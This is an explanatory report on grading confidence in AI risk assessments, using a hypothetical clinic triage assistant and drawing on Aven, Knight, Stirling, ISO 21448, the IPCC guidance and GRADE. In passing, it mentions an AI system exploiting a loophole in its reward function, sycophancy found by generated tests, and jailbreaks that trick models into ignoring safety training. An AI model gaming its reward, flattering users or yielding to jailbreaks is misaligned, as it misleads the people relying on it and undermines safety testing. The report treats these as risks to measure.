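# Confidence levels in AI risk assessment: known, partly known, uncertain and unknown risks

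## Severity, likelihood and confidence

Risk assessment means judging, before any harm happens, what an activity could do to things that people value. An assessment of an AI system usually rates how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The evidence for these two ratings may be plentiful or almost absent. A confidence grade is a third rating, of how well evidence and understanding support the first two.

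A hypothetical case shows why a risk assessment needs a rating for confidence as well as for severity and likelihood. A clinic uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The risk is that the assistant files a message about chest pain as routine and nobody reads it until the next day. The clinic has two estimates of how often the assistant misfiles urgent messages. For the first, staff ran 10,000 urgent messages from the clinic's own records through the assistant under working conditions, and it filed 100 of them (1%) as routine. The second comes from an engineer who ran no tests and estimated "about 1%" by thinking of similar products.

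A misfiled message does the same damage whichever estimate the clinic uses, and the likelihood is 1% in both. The two estimates therefore fall in the same cell of a risk matrix, the chart that plots severity against likelihood. But the estimate based on a count would hold up under considerable scrutiny, while the guess might be disproved by the first check. A manager who sees only the matrix cannot tell which estimate it shows.

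### The terms

Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) concluded that agreement on one set of definitions was unrealistic, and their *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* lists seven definitions of risk. Several of these combine the consequences of an activity with the uncertainty about them. The EU AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). Neither the probability nor the severity shows how much the assessor knows.

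Severity is the magnitude of the harm. A day's delay in handling a message does little harm if the message is about a prescription renewal, but great harm if it is about a heart attack. Likelihood means probability, and it needs a unit, such as per message or per year. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, from which a listener cannot tell what the forecaster counted. In the clinic, the assistant has only a 1% chance of misfiling each urgent message. If 5,000 urgent messages arrive in a year, it will misfile about 50 of them, and at least one misfiling that year is practically certain.

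Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Even if we knew that the assistant misfiles exactly 1% of urgent messages, we couldn't say which of tomorrow's messages it will get wrong, and batches of 1,000 urgent messages would typically contain about 4 to 16 errors. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. If nobody at the clinic has tried the assistant on messages in Polish, nobody knows its error rate there, and an afternoon of testing would help. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the practical distinction that more knowledge reduces epistemic uncertainty, while chance variation never goes away entirely.

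The confidence grade covers epistemic uncertainty. It rates what engineers call "strength of knowledge", which they judge from factors such as the amount of reliable data and the agreement among experts. A careful assessment based on little data yields weak knowledge, as Wilson and colleagues point out, but it may still be better work than one with good data and vaguely stated assumptions.

### A probability and the knowledge behind it

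Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, has long argued that a probability means little without the knowledge behind it. *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) describes a risk by five things: the events that might happen, their consequences, the uncertainty about both, the probabilities that express this uncertainty, and the assessor's background knowledge, K. K includes data, models, expert judgement and assumptions. Aven writes the probability of an event A as P(A|K), "the probability of A given K".

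P here is a degree of belief, which Aven explains with an urn. An engineer who says 1% is as unsure about the misfiling as she would be about drawing the only red ball from an urn of 100. P differs from the assistant's long-run error rate, which is a fact about the assistant that nobody knows exactly and that the 10,000 trials estimate. The trials also give staff good reason to assign 1% to the misfiling of the next urgent message, so P(A|K) = 0.01 for both them and the engineer, although the knowledge K behind their judgments is almost entirely different.

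Aven (2019) acknowledges in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* that an assessor can always assign P(A|K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K, even when K is weak. The assessor therefore also has to show how strong K is.

Suppose the engineer spells out her reasoning. She gives nine chances in ten to the idea (K₁) that the clinic's messages resemble those in the assistant's training data, in which case she expects it to misfile 0.5% of the urgent ones. She gives one chance in ten to the idea (K₂) that they do not, and then she expects 5.5%. Aven sets out the rule for combining such cases, which weights each probability by the belief in its assumption:

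P(A|K) = P(A|K₁)p₁ + P(A|K₂)p₂ = (0.005 × 0.9) + (0.055 × 0.1) = 0.01

Now suppose the clinic tries 100 new urgent messages, and the assistant misfiles five. The staff who made the count now have 105 failures in 10,100 trials, so their estimate rises from 1% to 1.04%. They should also ask whether something has changed, because five failures in 100 would be rare at a true rate of 1%. For the engineer, five failures are about 1,200 times as probable under K₂ as under K₁. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, therefore moves nearly all her belief to K₂, and her estimate rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

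Aven thinks analysts in her position would most likely report the separate figures as well as the combined one, which would help. But some of the background knowledge (K) would still be hidden. Her sum depends on the assumptions that only two cases exist and that the vendor will not replace the model next month. Aven considers it impossible in practice to turn every assumption into a term of the sum.

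An assessor who leaves out K does not tell the reader what has to be true for the probability to hold. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who assigns an illustrative 1% probability to an offshore diver developing health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There were no strong signs of trouble at the time, and many divers later suffered severe ill health. A bad outcome does not refute a probability, but a reader given only the 1% could not tell how little anyone understood about the long-term effects of diving.

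Aven's other main case is a real liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, with neighbours less than a kilometre away. The risk analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once, presumably from the sparks. They therefore did not study what would happen if a gas cloud drifted towards the public. Vinnem, a critic whom Aven cites, found no explanation of how such a cold, heavy gas could ignite that way, and no check of how the results would change if it did not. He also reported that when a contractor repeated the assessment with the engineering details, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high. Both teams may have calculated correctly, since the second knew far more about the plant. The operator had meanwhile declared the risk acceptable, and its main risk report did not contain the word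 "uncertainty".

Some AI risk assessment methods now require assessors to record K. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes one in which assessors rate severity and likelihood on fixed levels. Beside each rating, they record their key assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption changed. Vinnem found that the gas study lacked this last check.

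### Keynes and Knight

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this idea a chapter in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921, reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*). He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to the "weight" of the argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind it. In his example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the proportions in a second urn are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but it has more weight behind it for the first. Keynes acknowledged that there is often no way to say which of two bodies of evidence is greater, and he was not sure that the theory had much practical significance. Weight still has no generally accepted formal measure, according to *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018),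 which may be one reason to expect confidence grades to come in words and coarse steps.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed, from calculation or past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. (Elsewhere in this report, "risk" has its wider, ordinary sense.) A champagne maker who knows what share of his bottles will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no such statistics, so he must estimate the outcome and then judge how good his estimate is. Knight argued that action depends as much on that judgment as on the estimate itself. Westgren and Holmes (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Beliefs and Agency under Knightian Uncertainty*, regard this part of the book, about confidence in one's own beliefs, as its key and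 neglected element. Knight accepted that there is every gradation between risk and uncertainty. He also thought the distinction made no difference to how people act when a single decision is taken in isolation, which is close to the modern view that a probability already contains all that matters for a choice.

### Likelihood, intervals and a model's own confidence

In everyday speech, "I'm confident it will fail" means that failure is probable. A confidence grade, however, can be strong for an improbable harm and weak for a probable one. The clinic may have excellent evidence that the assistant almost never misfiles a message containing the words "chest pain", but only a nurse's impression that it misfiles half of all dictated messages. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that Keynes had to clarify in a footnote to a later book that by "very uncertain" he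 did not mean "very improbable". Aven considers a food safe only if the probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that probability is strong enough.

Statistical confidence intervals cause more confusion, because they share the word "confidence" and seem to show how much to trust an estimate. For the clinic's count, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. It indicates how much the result might vary if staff drew other samples of 10,000 from the same set of messages. It would be just as narrow if they had sampled from the wrong set, such as messages from before the clinic began treating children.

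Wilson and colleagues re-analysed a test in which a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates whose names signalled white or Black men. They compared the selection rates of the two groups and counted an outcome as discriminatory if the lower rate was less than 80% of the higher, a rule of thumb from employment law. The model discriminated in 55.4% of cases, with a 95% interval of 54.1% to 56.7%. When they lowered the threshold to about 67%, the point at which a difference becomes statistically significant with 50 candidates selected, the figure fell to 20.7%, with an interval of 19.7% to 21.8%. Changing the threshold moved the estimate by more than 30 percentage points, although each interval is less than three points wide.

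Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as epistemic uncertainty, but what counts as unfair is also partly a question of values, which no amount of data will settle. Aven and colleagues use a separate term, normative ambiguity, for disagreements about values. Either way, an interval is conditional on K, just as a single probability is. Many assessments give only a single figure. Of the 28 sets of results on hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 included no measure of variability.

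The confidence grade also differs from the confidence figure that a model gives with an answer. If the clinic's assistant prints "urgent, 97%" beside a message, that figure is an output of the system under assessment and concerns only that message. The grade is people's judgement of their evidence for a risk rating. Staff can use the printed figures as evidence for the grade if they collect all the messages that the assistant marked at 97% and count how many it sorted correctly. If the share is near 97%, the printed figures are well calibrated on messages of that kind. Until someone has made the count, a high printed figure is no reason to raise the grade.

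### Why knowledge about AI systems is often thin

Assessors of AI systems are often closer to the engineer than to the staff with their 10,000 trials. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this first to a lack of historical data. Outsiders also know less than developers because they usually have no access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

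Developers also have no complete blueprint of the logic inside a current AI model. Nobody designs its inner parts one by one, as an aircraft designer would, knowing what each is for; instead, an optimisation procedure fits billions of numbers to data. Research that tries to recover the logic afterwards has so far had limited success. Touzet and colleagues also think that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere.

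Opacity would matter less if every test were realistic, because errors can be counted without understanding what causes them. But conditions change, and without that understanding nobody can tell which changes are harmless, so each new one calls for new trials. The model changes too. The clinic's 10,000 trials describe the assistant as it was in the week of the test. If the vendor replaces the model in the spring, a misfiled message about chest pain is as dangerous as before and the register still shows 1%, but K has lost its main piece of evidence. Until the staff run their messages through the new version, their 1% is not much better supported than hers.

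## Sorting risks into known, partly known, uncertain and unknown

A confidence grade is useful only if two people who assess the same risk usually give it the same grade. One way to achieve this is for assessors to ask four questions in a fixed order.

1. Has anyone named the failure?
2. Does anyone understand its cause, at least well enough to say when it would become more or less common?
3. Has anyone measured how often it happens and how much harm it does, in conditions like those of use?
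4. Do independent assessors who see the same evidence arrive at similar estimates?

Nobody can grade a failure that has not been named, so it remains an unlisted risk. A risk is known if the answer to all four questions is yes. It is partly known if someone has made a relevant measurement, the assessors roughly agree, and they can state what is missing, such as an explanation of the cause. It is uncertain if there is some evidence but no relevant measurement, or if the assessors still disagree widely after seeing the evidence. It is unknown if there is no usable evidence, even if the risk has a name.

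Agreement comes last because it can lower a grade but never raise one. If five consultants agree that a failure is rare but have never counted how often it happens, their agreement doesn't show that it is rare. They also need to be independent, so two consultants who have read only the vendor's brochure count as one. Someone also has to decide how close estimates must be to count as agreement. The clinic from the previous section asks two outsiders to write down a likelihood before they confer, and treats them as agreeing if the higher figure is no more than three times the lower. The factor of three is arbitrary, but the clinic should choose a factor before it sees the estimates.

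### Four risks at the clinic

The clinic has now run its assistant for three months alongside the old procedure, and it wants to grade four risks.

The assistant also passes on requests for appointments, and the risk that it puts one on the wrong list is known. In 12,000 messages it misplaced 84 requests (0.7%). The harm is minor, usually a phone call and a day's wait. Staff read all 84 and found that nearly all mentioned two dates or asked for an appointment on someone else's behalf. They made the count in normal working conditions, and both assessors put the rate at just under 1%.

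Few patients write in Polish, but the harm could be severe. Since the clinic's first count, a Polish-speaking nurse has written 200 test emergencies, and the assistant filed six of them (3%) as routine. The vendor attributes the errors to the model having seen little Polish in training, which is plausible but unchecked. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A bigger problem is that one nurse wrote all 200 messages in correct Polish, while a frightened patient may misspell many words or switch to English. The assessors' estimates are 2% and 5%, which are close enough under the clinic's rule. The risk is partly known because staff have a relevant measurement and can say what it lacks.

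Nurses are supposed to look through the routine folder every afternoon, which would catch some misfiled emergencies. They may stop doing so as they come to trust the assistant, and a patient could die as a result. This risk is plausible, but it belongs in the uncertain category because three months is a short time for a habit to change, nobody has logged how often nurses open the folder, and the nurses' accounts conflict. One assessor expects nurses to be skipping 5% of checks a year from now, and the other expects 60%.

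The supplier plans to replace the model and has released no information about the new one. The clinic has never been through an update. The assessors could write down a number, but no evidence would support it. The assistant's behaviour after the update is therefore unknown, as is the severity of any harm.

| Risk | Severity | Cause understood? | Measured in conditions like use? | Assessors agree? | Grade |
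|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking errors | Minor | Yes | Yes, 84 in 12,000 | Yes | Known |
| Missed emergencies in Polish | Severe | In part | In part, 6 in 200 tests | Roughly | Partly known |
| Nurses checking less | Severe | Plausible, untested | No | No | Uncertain |
| Behaviour after the next model update | Not yet rateable | No | No | Nothing to compare | Unknown |

Severity does not affect how risks are sorted. The clinic has its best evidence about the risk that matters least. This pattern is probably common, because frequent minor errors supply the most data.

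No published framework appears to use exactly these four grades, so the definitions here are working ones. *The Idea of Precaution*, an essay on the ethics of regulating biotechnology, comes close, with four types of knowledge on which people base decisions about risk. The first is certainty that damage will or will not happen, which an assessor of AI systems will rarely have. The second, "complete or certain knowledge of the risk", means knowing the statistical probability of the damage, and is close to the known grade.

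Other schemes have more or fewer categories. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* mentions one with five levels of uncertainty. *Back to WHAT?*, on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, has three. People facing "risk" know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, those facing "strict uncertainty" know only the outcomes, and those in "ignorance" know only some of the outcomes and none of the probabilities. The Polish test fits none of the three well, because staff know something about the probability and also know why that knowledge is not enough.

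### Awareness and understanding

The most familiar way of sorting risks by how much is known about them is the Rumsfeld matrix, named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known knowns" and "unknown unknowns" at a press briefing in 2002. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* uses it to classify risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them.

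A known known is a risk that developers are aware of and understand. For example, a system may exploit a loophole in its reward function (the score that training pushes it to maximise) in a way that testers can reproduce. A known unknown is a risk that developers are aware of but do not understand. For example, they expect larger models to gain some abilities abruptly, but cannot predict which abilities or when. An unknown unknown is a risk that developers neither suspect nor understand.

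The remaining cell, the unknown known, covers types of failure that people understand in theory but existing tests don't look for. At the clinic, the receptionists may know that a nearby care home sends all its residents' messages from one account, so the assistant mistakes twenty people for one patient. If the manager who keeps the risk register has never heard of this, the register has no entry for the risk, although the manager could start grading it after one conversation with the receptionists.

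Each cell needs a different approach. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends measurement for known knowns and scenario modelling for known unknowns. For unknown knowns it recommends monitoring the system in use and reviewing assumptions, and for unknown unknowns a more open-ended exploration of how the system might fail. Similarly, AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, wants risk managers to use numbers where they can model a risk, and to work systematically through scenarios or sources of harm where the error bars would be unacceptably large.

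Most safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, deal with known knowns. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks and classed 170 (81%) as tests of known knowns, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Another 33 dealt with known unknowns, for instance by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Five dealt with unknown knowns, such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data, a problem that machine learning researchers have studied for years but safety testers seldom check for. The remaining two dealt with unknown unknowns.

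These counts rest on the judgement of one author, who classified each benchmark, and another, who checked the result. The 210 benchmarks were also not a random sample, because the researchers searched by keyword and kept adding benchmarks until they stopped finding new patterns. But the imbalance is too large for these problems to explain. Even if Yu and colleagues had wrongly put 30 benchmarks among the known knowns, the category would still contain two thirds of the total.

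The label "unknown unknowns" fits the search method of the two benchmarks in this category better than it fits the risks. In one of them, language models wrote the test questions, and the researchers found behaviour they had not been looking for, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy stopped being an unknown unknown once they published the finding.

The matrix is also coarser than the four grades, because it marks each risk as either understood or not and has no cell for a partly known risk. The nurses' checking and the next model update both count as known unknowns, although the clinic has some evidence about the nurses' checking and none about the update.

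There is a further difference, which matters more in practice. Yu and colleagues count a benchmark among the known knowns if it covers a documented failure with an established test, and the test need not resemble real use. Their own figures show how much this can hide. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, failed to refuse 19.4% of test prompts for sexual content and 15.2% of those about violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, sexual content came up in 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism in 0.79%. Multiplying the failure rate by the prevalence gives

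0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 1.15% of all queries for sexual content, and
0.152 × 0.0079 ≈ 0.12% for violence or extremism.

Two risks with similar test results differ almost tenfold once prevalence is taken into account. Yu and colleagues warn that the collection of conversations has its own biases and that they are not aiming for precise estimates. The calculation also assumes that the model fails as often on real queries as on test prompts. A risk that has a benchmark score but no evidence connecting it to actual use is partly known at best.

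### Unclear likelihoods and unclear outcomes

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy at the University of Sussex, uses a different division in his 2010 essay *Keep it complex*, based on how well people know the possible outcomes and their likelihoods. He speaks of "risk", in roughly Knight's narrow sense, when people know both. This category suits frequent incidents in familiar settings, such as the clinic's booking errors. "Uncertainty" means that people know the outcomes but not the likelihoods. It is typical of rare events, changing conditions and anything that depends on human behaviour, and the nurses' checking is a clear example. "Ignorance" means that people know neither, and "we don't know what we don't know". One of his examples is the halogenated hydrocarbons, chemicals that seemed inert and harmless until researchers belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the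 ozone layer. Nobody had formally listed that danger as a possible risk, and the early warnings came from dissenters.

Stirling's remaining category, "ambiguity", has no counterpart among the four grades. It arises when experts disagree about what to count as a harm, or what to compare the technology with. Suppose a parent's message about a feverish child waits until evening. One doctor at the clinic might call this a failure and another might call it ordinary service. Even if both accept the 1% error rate, the assistant looks bad compared with perfect sorting and possibly good compared with the overworked receptionists who did the job before. Stirling lists several questions a regulator might ask, including "what is safest?", "is this tolerable?" and "is this worse than what we have now?", and the answers can differ even when the data are the same. The clinic therefore has to choose a definition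 of harm, write it down, and grade the risk under that definition. If the doctors cannot agree on a definition, it is more honest to record a separate entry for each one than to combine them into a single vague entry.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp, and risks do not always move toward "known". *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* cites Stirling's point that new knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew. At the clinic, for example, five failures in 100 new messages made staff wonder whether conditions had changed. Further testing can therefore lower a grade, and if an organisation blames testers whenever that happens, people will soon test less.

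Some writers would not use the word "risk" for poorly understood cases. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that when an AI system's effects are unprecedented and hard to predict in context, neither the harms nor their probabilities can be calculated, and that calling them risks implies a degree of control over the future that nobody has. The philosopher Dominic Roser, in a paper summarised in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about uncertainty in general. He argues that people almost always have some subjective probability, and that they should use the best one available even if it is poorly supported. On his view, the distinction between risk and uncertainty therefore makes no practical difference.

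Roser's argument is persuasive when someone must choose now, on the existing evidence. It resembles Knight's concession about a single decision taken in isolation. But the clinic can also postpone the update or spend a week testing the new model first. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much new evidence might change the probability. A clinic that had discarded the grade would not know what to spend the week testing. The choice of word matters little as long as nobody mistakes a number in the register for a measurement.

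### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving face a similar sorting problem. Their standard for it is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still mistake a shadow for an obstacle. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which applies the standard to software that plans a car's path, explains that the weakness behind such harm can lie in the specification or in the technical performance. The clinic's trouble with Polish could be either. Perhaps nobody told the supplier that patients write in Polish, or perhaps the supplier knew and the model isn't good enough.

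The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, and area 2 contains known hazardous ones. Area 3 contains unknown hazardous scenarios, and area 4 contains unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

Scenarios move between areas as engineers discover them and change the system. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that produces layouts with clutter, narrow passages or blocked views and runs an autonomous system through them in a simulator. When a layout makes the navigation software cross a safety boundary, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario. They can then treat it as area 2 because they know about it, and it belongs in area 1 once they have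 changed the system enough to make the risk acceptable.

"Known" means much less in the standard than it does in the four grades. A scenario counts as known once someone has identified it, which answers only the first of the four questions. The skipped checks at the clinic and the missed emergencies in Polish would both go into area 2, although the clinic knows far more about the missed emergencies. Placing a scenario in area 1 also involves a judgement about its safety, whereas grading a risk as known does not, so a known risk may be intolerable.

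The schemes correspond only loosely:

| Grade | Awareness matrix | Stirling's division | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known known | Risk | Area 2, or area 1 once the risk is acceptable |
| Partly known | Between known known and known unknown | Between risk and uncertainty | The same |
| Uncertain | Known unknown | Uncertainty | Area 2 |
| Unknown, but named | Known unknown | Ignorance, for the most part | Area 3, until someone specifies a scenario |
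| Unlisted | Unknown unknown or unknown known | Ignorance | Area 3 |

### Boundary cases

The clinic's original count measured the rate of misfiled urgent messages well. But suppose that staff read all 100 of the messages that the assistant got wrong and found no pattern, leaving the cause unexplained. Developers cannot fully explain how a current AI model works inside, so if understanding a cause required that, no failure of such a model could count as known. The second question therefore requires only enough understanding to say when the failure would become more or less common. The booking errors meet this standard, because staff can predict that they will increase in the school holidays, when parents book for their children. The misfiled urgent messages do not, so they are only partly known despite the large sample.

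People can reasonably rely on results they can't explain as long as conditions stay the same. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and they were right to rely on the results they saw. But if a flu epidemic doubles the number of messages, staff will have no idea whether the 1% still holds, while they can make a reasonable guess about booking errors.

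In the opposite case, everyone understands the cause but nobody has measured the rate. Suppose the clinic's software cuts off every message after 2,000 characters, so the assistant never sees an emergency that the patient mentions at the very end. Until someone measures how often patients write that much and leave the chest pain until last, the risk is uncertain rather than unknown, because a clear mechanism is some evidence. Staff can often improve on this quickly. If they find that 60 of 12,000 messages went over the limit, then at most 0.5% of messages can have lost their endings. The risk becomes partly known within an hour, because staff now have a relevant measurement and can state what it leaves out, which is how many of the 60 were emergencies.

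Risks are harder to classify when confident experts disagree. Stirling describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave no range of uncertainty, or a tiny one, so a minister who read only one would have thought the matter nearly settled. But results differed between studies by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Together, the studies justify a rating no higher than "uncertain", even though each would have earned a good grade alone.

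The same applies at the clinic if one assessor is sure that nurses will keep checking and the other is sure that they will stop. Averaging their estimates of 5% and 60% gives 32.5%, which neither of them believes. The clinic should grade the risk uncertain, keep both figures, and ask each assessor for reasons. Sometimes one has seen evidence that the other has not, and their estimates converge once they share it. They may also mean different things by "checking", which is Stirling's ambiguity again. Stirling also warns that expert committees face pressure to reach a consensus. Agreement reached under that pressure does not answer the fourth question, so the assessors should write down their figures before they talk.

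The last boundary case is a known risk after the model changes, through a new release or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The count of 84 in 12,000 is then out of date, as the clinic's 1% would be. The sensible default is to lower the grade for booking errors from known to uncertain. Partly known would be fair if the supplier can show that the update did not change how the model handles dates, or if the new version has been tested on a few hundred messages. A full count with the new version would restore the original grade.

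A grade applies only to a particular version of the system, even if the risk will probably turn out much the same after a change. Otherwise, people could keep using a grade without noticing that its evidence no longer applies. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), on software that acts under delegated authority, points out that an executive may accept a risk on the basis of a summary, and that an auditor may later have to work out whether the accepted risk matched the system as deployed.

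### Risks that have no entry

All four questions apply only to failures that have been named. An unlisted risk has no name, so an assessor cannot look for its cause, count it or ask a colleague for a second estimate. Adding "other risks: unknown" to the register does not help much, because that entry applies to every system and would be the same after a year of searching as on the first day.

ISO 21448 treats known and unknown scenarios differently. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure. Engineers evaluate the hazardous scenarios they have identified, both part by part and in the whole vehicle. For those they have not identified, they must show that the total remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion they set in advance. The recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads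 and long-term fleet tests.

An example in the standard concerns automatic emergency braking. The danger is that the system brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into the vehicle. The standard's example accepts the risk if such braking is no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. To find the benchmark, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, A:

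B = M / A

If vehicles in some country covered 600 billion kilometres and had 300,000 rear-end collisions (round figures for illustration), B would be 2 million kilometres per collision. The engineers then drive test cars and count every instance of needless braking, whether it was caused by a shadow, a drifting plastic bag or something nobody has thought of. They don't need to identify the causes, because they are counting the result that all the causes share.

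A clinic can do something similar. Suppose it audits 1,000 urgent messages and finds 12 that nobody read on the day they arrived. The listed risks account for nine of them. The other three, 0.3% of the messages audited, are evidence about the unlisted causes of delay as a group, which nobody could have graded one by one beforehand.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it can require too much testing. Betschinske and colleagues found that the test distances become impractical for highly automated vehicles, and that no shortcut in the literature can fully replace driving on real roads. Very rare causes may also never turn up in a test of feasible length. Second, engineers have to repeat the whole calculation for each hazardous behaviour they have identified, such as needless braking, so the total covers unlisted causes of a listed harm but leaves out unlisted harms. The clinic's audit would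 catch a broken mail filter but not the assistant quoting one patient's symptoms in a reply to another, because nobody was counting such disclosures.

Assessors can only search for unknown risks, using methods that range from reviewing incident reports to open-ended attempts to make the system fail, and leave a margin for what the search misses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk for this purpose. The size of the buffer is a matter of judgement, because nobody has the evidence needed to determine it.

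## Scales for grading the evidence

The clinic's four questions are a working scheme for one register. Climate scientists, doctors, intelligence analysts and engineers have graded evidence for decades, and each profession has published instructions for doing so. They use similar words but assign grades by different methods, so the same evidence can receive a higher grade on one scale than on another.

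The risk that the clinic's assistant will miss emergencies described in Polish is a good trial case, because the evidence for it is of middling quality. The assistant missed six of the nurse's 200 test emergencies (3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%), and the two outside assessors roughly agreed.

### Evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments, and its findings rest on anything from measurements to expert opinion. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how IPCC authors should grade these findings.

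A chapter team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates agreement as low, medium or high. These two ratings place the finding in one of nine cells on a grid, and the team uses that position to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence increases as the evidence becomes more robust and agreement rises. No fixed rule links a cell to a level, so two teams may choose different levels for the same cell. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

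Likelihood has its own scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that a level of confidence is not a probability, and that they should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows.

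The authors usually give either a confidence level or a probability. They should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they need not state the confidence. This is awkward for a risk register, which needs a likelihood in every row, including rows with poor evidence. Aven's practice of stating the probability and the strength of knowledge side by side suits a register better.

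The evidence for the Polish messages is limited because it comes from one test with one writer, while agreement is medium. The guidance has no explicit rule for this combination, so the clinic has to use its judgement, and "low confidence" seems fair. The entry could read, "The assistant misses 1% to 6% of emergencies in Polish (low confidence)."

When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest grading the cause and the effect separately. For example, nurses may stop checking the routine folder. The clinic knows little about whether they will, but it can be very confident that if they do, misfiled emergencies will wait longer. A single grade for both would hide the part that the clinic knows well.

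### Starting high and subtracting

Medical reviewers mostly use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Cochrane, the organisation best known for systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted it. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the certainty of the evidence on one drug may be high for survival and low for side effects.

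The type of study sets the starting grade. In *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), trials start high and observational studies start low. Reviewers then look for five possible faults, each of which can lower the grade by one or two levels, to a minimum of very low. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) also covers diagnostic tests, the closest match to an assistant that sorts messages. A sound study of a diagnostic test's accuracy starts high, so the Polish test can start there too.

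| Reason to lower the grade | What reviewers ask | The test in Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the way the study was run distort the result? | No obvious problem |
| Inconsistency | Do studies disagree for no clear reason? | Only one test, so nothing to compare |
| Indirectness | Do the people or conditions differ from those that matter? | One nurse's correct Polish stands in for frightened patients: down one |
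| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible results too wide? | 1% to 6%: down one |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results missing? | The clinic ran the test and reported all of it |

The test drops from high to low. A strict reviewer might take off two levels for indirectness and end at very low.

Reviewers can also raise a grade, usually for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. They can raise the grade one level if the risk doubles or halves, and two levels if the risk changes fivefold.

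Schünemann and colleagues define certainty, for someone summarising research, as certainty that the estimate is close to the truth and, for someone writing a guideline, as certainty that the estimate is good enough to support the recommendation. Suppose the clinic will stop using the assistant for Polish if it misses more than 0.5% of emergencies. The whole range from 1% to 6% is above that limit, so imprecision no longer matters and the grade rises to moderate. Indirectness matters less too, since misspelled messages are more likely to confuse the assistant than to help it. An assessor therefore has to write down the claim before grading it, because the same 200 messages give poor support to "the rate is 3%" and fairly good support to "the rate is above 0.5%".

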